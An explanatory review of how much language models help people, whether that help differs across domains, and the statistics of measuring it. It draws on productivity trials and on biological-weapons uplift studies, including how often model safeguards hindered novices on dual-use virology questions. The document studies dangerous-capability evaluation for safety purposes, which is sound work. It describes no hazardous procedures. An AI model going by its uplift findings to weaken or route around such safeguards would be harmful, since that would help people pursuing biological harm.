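# Whether language models help more in some domains than others, and what that means for restricting dangerous capabilities

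## What is uplift, and what would make it specific to a domain?

Language models are computer programs that, after training on very large collections of documents, can answer questions and write text and code. People use them for office work, programming, study and scientific research. The models can also answer questions about pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computers. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Several developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds. Many of those thresholds depend on how much the model would help someone do serious harm.

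Uplift is the common term for how much better a person does a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A domain is a field of knowledge and practice, such as virology, software or radiological hazards. If models give far more uplift in one dangerous domain than in others, developers may be able to restrict help in that domain without restricting it elsewhere, but this option is weaker if uplift is similar across domains.

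### Uplift is a comparison

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studies planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines uplift as the increase in what a non-expert can do with a model, relative to public tools alone. By this definition, a model gives almost no uplift if it repeats a fact that any search engine would find in a minute, however hazardous the fact. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against an appropriate base case.

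The base case is hard to choose. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Some studies give the comparison group a search engine, others give it human experts or other software, and the same model will show a different uplift in each. The base case also changes over time. As free models improve and search engines build AI into their results, a new model may add little to what people already have, even while what they can do with all these tools keeps growing.

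Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. RAND's broad sense is the useful one for comparing domains because it covers both office work and weapons planning. Measured uplift can be zero or negative, even though the word suggests an improvement.

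A model's own test score differs from uplift, which also depends on whether the person asks the right question, notices a wrong answer and can carry out the advice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A model's score can also understate uplift, because a person can question a model for hours and check one model against another, which a test with a single question and answer does not capture.

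### The standard trial

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with and without a model, so researchers usually compare groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used an especially careful version of this design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models and the internet and 76 to a control group with the internet only. Random assignment makes the groups likely to start out alike in ability and motivation, so a difference at the end is probably due to the models.

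Safety researchers favour novices because the frameworks are mostly about whether a model would enable people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But studies define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues allowed at most two weeks of hands-on experience. Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course in every domain except nuclear, because they reasoned that a person with no training could not act on a model's answers.

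Keeping the control group away from models takes work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations, that anyone can open a chatbot at home, whereas placebo patients in a drug trial cannot easily obtain the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 control participants still reported occasionally using AI tools. Such use usually makes uplift look smaller than it is.

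Participants know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and their expectations of AI may change how hard they try. Graders can be kept from knowing which group produced the work they assess. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples and mixed the groups together before assessment. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote plans for experts to score, and staff removed stray remarks that a model had supplied something.

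Even a well-run trial measures only how well people use models at the time, not how well they will use them a few years after release. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers confuse the two. METR notes that 40% of the participants with models in the trial by Hong and colleagues never uploaded an image, although models can help troubleshoot experiments from photographs. Such choices, along with the choice of tasks, help to explain why trials with novices in biology have produced very different results, from a fourfold gain in accuracy to no significant gain on the main outcome.

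### Three measures of one result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the control group succeed at a task in one domain and 20% of the people with a model do. In a second domain, the rates are 60% and 70%. Researchers commonly express the gain in three ways. They can subtract one success rate from the other, divide one rate by the other to get the risk ratio, or divide the odds (successes per failure) to get the odds ratio. In the first domain, the odds are 20 to 80 with a model and 10 to 90 without, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

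| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a model | 10% | 60% |
| Success with a model | 20% | 70% |
| Difference in success rates | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.56 |

By the first measure uplift is equal in the two domains. By the other two it is clearly larger in the first. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out how to compare effects on each scale. Write p₀ and p₁ for the success rates without and with a model in the first domain, and q₀ and q₁ for the same rates in the second. Then:

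- on the scale of differences, (q₁ − q₀) − (p₁ − p₀) = 0, where 0 means equal uplift
- on the scale of risk ratios, (q₁/q₀) ÷ (p₁/p₀) = 0.58, where 1 means equal uplift
- on the scale of odds ratios, the same division gives 0.69, where 1 again means equal uplift.

Better data would not remove this disagreement. When two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Here, both the domain and the model affect success. To match the first domain's gain of 10 points, the second must reach a success rate of 70%. Matching its odds ratio would require 77%, and matching its risk ratio would require 120%, which is impossible. When many people already succeed without help, the risk ratio cannot rise much.

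The risk ratio can also change which domain appears to gain more, depending on whether a researcher counts successes or failures. With the model, failures fall from 90% to 80% in the first domain, a drop of one ninth, and from 40% to 30% in the second, a drop of one quarter, so the second domain now appears to gain more. Odds ratios avoid this reversal, but they depend heavily on the starting rate, a problem that *Distributional interaction* examines for studies of disease. A rise from 10% to 15% and a rise from 60% to 90% both have a risk ratio of 1.5, but their odds ratios are 1.6 and 6.

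For decisions about restriction, the difference in success rates is often the most direct measure, since it gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try. When success is rare, a small difference can hide a large relative increase. A rise from 1% to 3% is only two points, but it triples the number of people who succeed. It is safest to report both success rates, because readers can calculate any of the measures from them. Published studies use different scales, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly to see which domain gains most. Hong and colleagues report risk ratios, Zhang and colleagues report a multiple of accuracy, and Gupta and colleagues report a difference that must reach a tenth of the scoring range to count.

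### Three hypotheses about where uplift falls

Uplift might be general. METR remarks that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. If that carries over to the people who use models, novices should gain about as much in virology as in software, after adjusting for the measure used and their starting success rate, and each stronger model should raise the gain in all domains together. Developers would then struggle to limit dangerous help without also limiting useful help, and would have to rely more on controlling who gets access. The correlation supports this view only indirectly, because it is between models' scores, not between the gains people make by using them.

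Uplift might instead depend on the domain. Training data may cover one field better than another, and a search engine may already give a novice most of what they need in one field but very little in another. Gupta and colleagues hold this view and argue that evaluators must test each domain separately. If they are right, people doing the same kind of task, such as writing a plan, will gain more in some domains than in others, and the ranking of domains will stay the same when the task changes. A developer could then restrict a narrow field without making the model much less useful in others.

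The last possibility is that uplift depends on the kind of task, whatever the domain. Models work with text, so they may help a person who needs an explanation or code more than one who needs manual skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, expect that failures are likely where AI, people and equipment interact. In a trial of four workplace tasks by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, people with AI scored 25% more points on average, but the effect varied by task. If this hypothesis is right, AI should help about as much with a written troubleshooting question in virology as with one in electronics, but to a different degree with a laboratory procedure in virology. Restricting a whole domain would then block a lot of harmless help, and it would make more sense to restrict particular kinds of assistance or guard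 the steps at which people still fail.

These hypotheses could each be partly right, and existing studies make them hard to separate because domain and task tend to change together. Hong and colleagues tested biology at the laboratory bench, and Gupta and colleagues tested weapons planning on paper. Programmers do their whole job on a computer. If they gain more from a model than novices in a laboratory do, the reason could be the domain or the kind of task. Separating the two requires testing the same kind of task in several domains, or several kinds of task in one domain.

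### Testing the difference itself

Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, by convention less than one time in twenty (p < 0.05). A significant gain in one domain and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the domains differ.

In one invented trial, a model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4 points. In a second, it raises the rate by 6 points with the same standard error. The first result is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13). But the gains differ by only 4 points, and that difference has a standard error of about 5.7 points because both estimates carry chance error. If the model's true effect were the same in both trials, chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time (p = 0.48).

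In their trial, Hong and colleagues examined whether a participant's score on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.95 (p = 0.020) in the internet group and 1.84 (p = 0.075) in the group with models. These odds ratios are almost the same, and the direct test of whether the effect of model access varied with reasoning ability gave p = 0.90. The fact that only the first odds ratio was statistically significant is therefore not evidence that models made reasoning ability matter less.

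*Principles and Guidelines* accordingly tells researchers to test such differences directly, with an interaction term, instead of running a separate test in each subgroup. This advice also applies to domains. Gupta and colleagues base their conclusion that uplift is domain-dependent on separate comparisons within each domain, each judged against a fixed threshold. Even when the true gains in two domains are close, one can pass such a threshold while the other narrowly misses it.

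Testing directly whether uplift differs between two domains takes many more participants than measuring average uplift. If the same number of participants is split between two domains as well as two groups, the standard error of the comparison doubles. Bringing it back down takes four times as many participants, which is the figure *Principles and Guidelines* gives. That is enough only if the difference between the domains is as large as the average uplift. If the difference is half as large, the test needs sixteen times as many. Uplift trials are seldom that big. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

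## How evenly do models help with ordinary work?

Researchers have tested AI on harmless work far more often than on dangerous work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents compile and update, covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Results like these give a baseline for comparing dangerous domains. If gains on harmless tasks range from nothing to a doubling, a gap of that size between virology and radiological planning does not show that either domain is unusual.

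### Writing, customer support and consulting

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first large trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders scored their texts 18% higher.

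*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied a company that gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Among 5,179 agents, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14% overall and by 34% for the newest and least skilled. The literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes that the tool did not significantly help the most skilled agents.

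Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, consultants with the model completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. Other consultants analysed a business case that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's ability, and those with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The trial shows that a strong model can make skilled people perform worse. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the task for that purpose.

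### Programming

Many of these trials tested programmers, and their results vary widely. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those given GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, took 55.8% less time. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a similar tool to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Completed tasks rose by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a trial with 96 Google engineers, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error.

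Percentage cuts in time and percentage rises in completed tasks are on different scales. Someone who takes 21% less time does about 27% more work per hour, which is close to the 26% rise in completed tasks. Someone who takes 55.8% less time does about 126% more.

METR then found the opposite effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

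METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two groups differ.

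METR calls this trial an unreliable guide to the current effect. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

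Surveys give larger estimates. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on how the question was worded. People may use AI for quick extra tasks that matter little, which would explain part of the gap between speed and value. METR also doubts the size of the reported gains because developers in its 2025 trial had greatly misjudged their own speed. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

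Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but employees usually choose when to start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues check before accepting. By April 2026, the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21 to 44, or 2.09 times the starting level.

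Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company. After allowing for these, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also say that the company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

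### More activity than finished work

A pull request is only one step towards usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for the same developers. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

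Demirer and colleagues studied coding tools ranging from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision. Developers who had adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 180%, and pull requests rose by about 150%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of packaged software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases in later stages to the steps that still need human effort, such as reviewing code. They also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release.

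This study was observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would inflate the estimates for code and commits. But that would not easily explain why the gain is so much smaller for releasing software than for writing code, because all the figures come from the same developers and the same method.

The company that He and colleagues studied ran into a similar limit. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review took over much of the work. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure is crude and would miss many defects.

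*Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern outside software, in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved how customer-service agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

The size of uplift therefore depends on which stage of a process researchers measure. This is another reason not to compare the written plans in Gupta and colleagues' study directly with the laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial.

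The table sets out the main results. A negative figure for time means faster work.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model period | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 453 professionals | Early 2023 | Time; graded quality | −40%; +18% |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer support | 5,179 agents | 2020–21 | Problems solved per hour | About +14% |
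| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Product development | Consultants, part of a trial of 758 | 2023 | Graded quality | About +40% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Business case chosen to defeat the model | Other consultants in the same trial | 2023 | Correct answers | −19 points |
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Building a web server | Programmers | 2022 | Time | −55.8% |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Everyday programming at three companies | 4,867 developers | 2022–23 | Completed tasks | +26% |
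| Paradis and colleagues | One complex programming task | 96 Google engineers | 2024 | Time | About −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks in mature projects | 16 experienced developers | February–June 2025 | Time | +19% |
| METR | Developers' own tasks | 10 returning and 47 new developers | From August 2025 | Time | −18% and −4%, neither significant |
| He and colleagues | Everyday programming at one company | 802 developers | 2024–26 | Pull requests | +46% |
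| Demirer and colleagues | Programming on GitHub | More than 100,000 developers | 2022–26 | Commits; releases | +180%; +30% |

### Do weaker performers gain more?

Economists call it skill-levelling when a tool helps weaker performers more than stronger ones and so narrows the gap between them. All three early studies of office workers found this effect. Noy and Zhang reported less inequality among writers who used ChatGPT than among those who didn't. In the study of support agents, the least skilled gained far more than the best. In the consulting trial, people who had scored below average on an earlier test improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

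A likely reason is that the model passes on what good workers already do. The support tool was trained on past conversations, and *Generative AI in Action* describes the study's evidence as consistent with good practice spreading to less skilled agents. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on work like their own.

Some of the levelling may come from how researchers measure it. The consulting figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without help. People who start near the top of a grading scale also have less room to improve. Researchers can account for the first problem by randomly assigning who gets AI and comparing weak performers who have it with equally weak performers who don't, but this doesn't give people near the top of the scale more room to improve.

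The gap between workers can also narrow partly because the best ones do worse. At Alibaba, the AI tool disrupted the routines of the top-performing agents. In such cases, only part of the narrowing is uplift for weaker workers.

In programming, the evidence is mixed. The three company trials found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active ones, though a developer may be inactive on GitHub for reasons unrelated to skill. A study by He and colleagues found gains of 27% for the most junior grade of engineer, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the grade above, but these differences were not statistically significant. Managers gained 86%, perhaps because many had written little code before.

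In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI had raised output by only 3.6%. Nearly all of that gain went to experienced programmers, which widened the gap between them and less experienced ones.

The pattern has also reversed outside programming. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Businesses that were already doing well gained from it, and struggling ones did worse.

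Differences in how much judgement users must apply to the model's answers could explain most of these results, though none of the trials tests this directly. A weak performer can use a suggested reply to a customer almost as it stands. With business advice or code for a large system, the user has to decide which suggestions are good, and more skilled people are probably better at that. If so, models should narrow the gap between weak and strong performers less, or even widen it, as a task demands more judgement.

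Extending these results to novices in dangerous domains is risky because even the least skilled people in these trials were employees hired and trained for their jobs. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, recruited people with almost no laboratory experience. The 34% gain among new support agents is not a basis for predicting how much people like that would gain.

Performing better with a model doesn't mean that a person has learned the skill. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found no significant overall effect on exam results. The effect depended heavily on whether students could still use AI in the exam.

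### Which differences survive differences in design?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies across a range of tasks and industries, estimated an average gain of 17%. It also found some evidence that gains were larger in experiments than in studies that rely on events outside the researchers' control. The individual results vary so much that the average is of limited use.

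In programming, much of the variation between studies appears to come from the setting, which accounted for about 36% of it in Maier and colleagues' analysis. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between people with and without AI in standard deviations. The average was 0.73 in laboratory trials, 0.19 in studies inside companies and 0.01 in studies of open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, whereas a developer at work has to fit new code into a large existing system.

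In the table, results for programming alone range from 55.8% less time to 19% more. That range is at least as wide as the gap between writing and customer support, so readers cannot use the table to rank occupations by uplift. The tools also changed. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40%, and that adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%. A writing trial from 2023 and a programming study from 2026 therefore differ in the model as well as the task.

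Comparisons within one study are more useful because the tools and method stay the same. A study by He and colleagues compared developers at the same company working on newer and older code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the gap. Even so, the result may help explain why Becker and colleagues found a slowdown among people working on mature projects.

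*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) covers many more tasks with a single measure. Workers reported how much time AI saved them on 156 tasks, and the average saving was 1.9%. Savings reached 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis and 9.8% for preparing educational materials. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mostly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints. These figures are self-reported, and METR's trial found self-reports to be badly wrong about the size of savings. However, workers would have to be wrong in different directions for different tasks to produce this whole pattern.

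Reviews of experiments also suggest that the gain from AI depends on the task. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those without it. They estimate that about 93% of the variation in gains reflects real differences between studies, whereas uniform uplift would put that share near zero.

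People gained much more when the AI alone was better at the task than the person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same team, found the same pattern in a largely separate set of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. One weakness of the newer review is that AI agents extracted the data and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Its comparisons between kinds of task are also exploratory.

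The 2024 review's best-known comparison does not measure uplift, because it sets people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combinations did worse in decision tasks, where people choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people write or design something, the effect was not significantly different from zero (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but these results do not show that AI fails to help people make decisions.

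An experiment described in the 2024 review illustrates the distinction. People had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. With its help, their accuracy on the hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, an uplift of 14 points, although the AI would have done better alone. On the birds, accuracy rose from 81% to 90%, higher than either the people or the AI achieved alone. The uplift was larger on the hotel reviews in percentage points but larger on the birds by odds ratio (2.1 against 1.8), so even this well-matched comparison does not give a single ranking.

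Uplift on harmless tasks clearly varies. The best-supported differences are between kinds of task and between stages of the same job, and the evidence does not support a ranking of whole occupations. This favours the hypothesis that uplift depends on the kind of task rather than on the domain, although few of these studies set out to compare the two. A dangerous domain is exceptional only if its uplift exceeds that on harmless tasks of the same kind, for people with similar experience at the same stage of the work. For example, the larger estimates for novices in computer attacks need to be compared with estimates for novices doing harmless technical work. METR's trials cannot provide that comparison because their participants were experienced developers.

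## How much do models help novices with biology?

Early studies of uplift in biology found little or none. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. On average, plans written with one model scored slightly lower than plans written without a model, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the novices' plans had major flaws even when the novices had a model.

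This was weak evidence that models could not help. A study of 36 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) reduced refusals by using a research version of GPT-4. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what people can do with current models.

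### Large gains on written tests

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks with much stronger models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer tasks that involved coding. Each of them usually did a single task, either with models or without.

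Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so by this measure novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong. The paper's abstract describes them as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 21 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or 18% accuracy. Accuracy itself was therefore about three and a half times as high with models, an increase of roughly 12 percentage points.

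The gain varied widely between tasks. The table gives four results, including the largest gain Zhang and colleagues report and the only test set on which novices with models did no better.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
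| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points (not significant) | 0.9 |

The choice of measure again changes the ranking. The gain on the human pathogen test was larger than the gain on the virology test in percentage points, but smaller as a ratio. The coding task in the table was one of three. Novices with models also did significantly better on the second, but nobody scored above zero on the third, with or without a model.

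Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts, produced a null result. This is probably in part because Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. If a model adds little once a novice has the right source, finding that source may account for much of the uplift on the other tests. However, only 15 people did this exercise, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so the result does not show that models are useless for such work.

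The results on written questions also come from only ten people. They answered many questions, but typically two people attempted each one. If several of the ten were unusually good or bad at using models, the average would shift noticeably. The participants also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist with a hard virology question when they had only a search engine. This may have made the gain from models look larger than it would be for motivated people.

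### Is the gain larger for dangerous biology?

If uplift were specific to dangerous subjects, novices would gain more on questions about pathogens than on questions about ordinary biology. The study's best comparison for the pathogen questions is the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers common laboratory techniques. It has the same format as the virology and human pathogen tests, in which a person must select all the correct statements and no others.

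Novices with models scored 25.3% on this test, so they gained at most about 25 points over people with only the internet. If the internet-only group scored between 5% and 10%, as on the two pathogen tests, the gain was 15 to 20 points. That would be somewhat less than the 23 and 31 points gained on the pathogen tests, but with ten participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, is less suitable for this comparison because each question has a single right answer, so guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. On the pathogen tests, each question has at least four statements to judge, so guessing succeeds at most one time in sixteen. Novices with models scored 42.2% on LAB-Bench, only 1.7 times what guessing among four options would give. Comparing ratios across the tests would therefore make uplift in ordinary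 biology look small, however much the models helped.

Experts using the internet but no models scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the human pathogen test, and novices with models beat them on both. On the test of ordinary molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and stayed ahead of the novices. These results don't show that models help more in dangerous subjects, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The gap between the groups also depends on how well the experts knew each test's subject, so it doesn't measure how much the models helped.

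### Novices got less from the models than the models could give

Models working alone sometimes scored much higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. On the human pathogen test, novices with models did about as well as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But some participants found questions from that test posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early.

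Many novices struggled to tell good answers from bad ones. About 83% of those with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices rejected correct advice. Novices were also overconfident, with or without models. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%. Such overconfidence could do more harm in a laboratory than on a written test, because a single mistake could waste days of work.

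The models' safeguards seem to have caused these novices few problems. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. However, the researchers used a language model to look for signs of difficulty in participants' written comments, so anyone who did not mention safeguards was counted as having had no difficulty. The labels may also be unreliable, because "LLM refusal" was recorded for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model that could refuse them.

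When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests, so some safeguards were in place. The novices were also answering test questions, many of them about ordinary biology, which a model has less reason to refuse than an openly harmful request. The 89.6% figure is therefore evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from getting help with dual-use questions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would stop someone who asked for help with an attack.

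### Writing a laboratory protocol

A protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to practical use than a test answer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

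This figure is also an odds ratio, so it does not mean that nearly five times as many people succeeded. If 10% of people with only the internet wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies that 34% of those with models did. If 40% of the internet group succeeded, it implies that 76% of the model group did. Gains of 24 or 36 percentage points would both be large.

AISI grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It has also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scale reflects what works, which makes the result more convincing than a score based only on how plausible the text looks. But the non-experts in this comparison only had to write a feasible protocol, meaning one that could work if someone carried it out properly.

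### Smaller gains in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the work themselves. Its 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using materials that posed little risk. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and supplies to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so any shortfall in uplift was not due to them.

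The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table also gives the result for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
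| Basic pipetting | 82% | 78% | +4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
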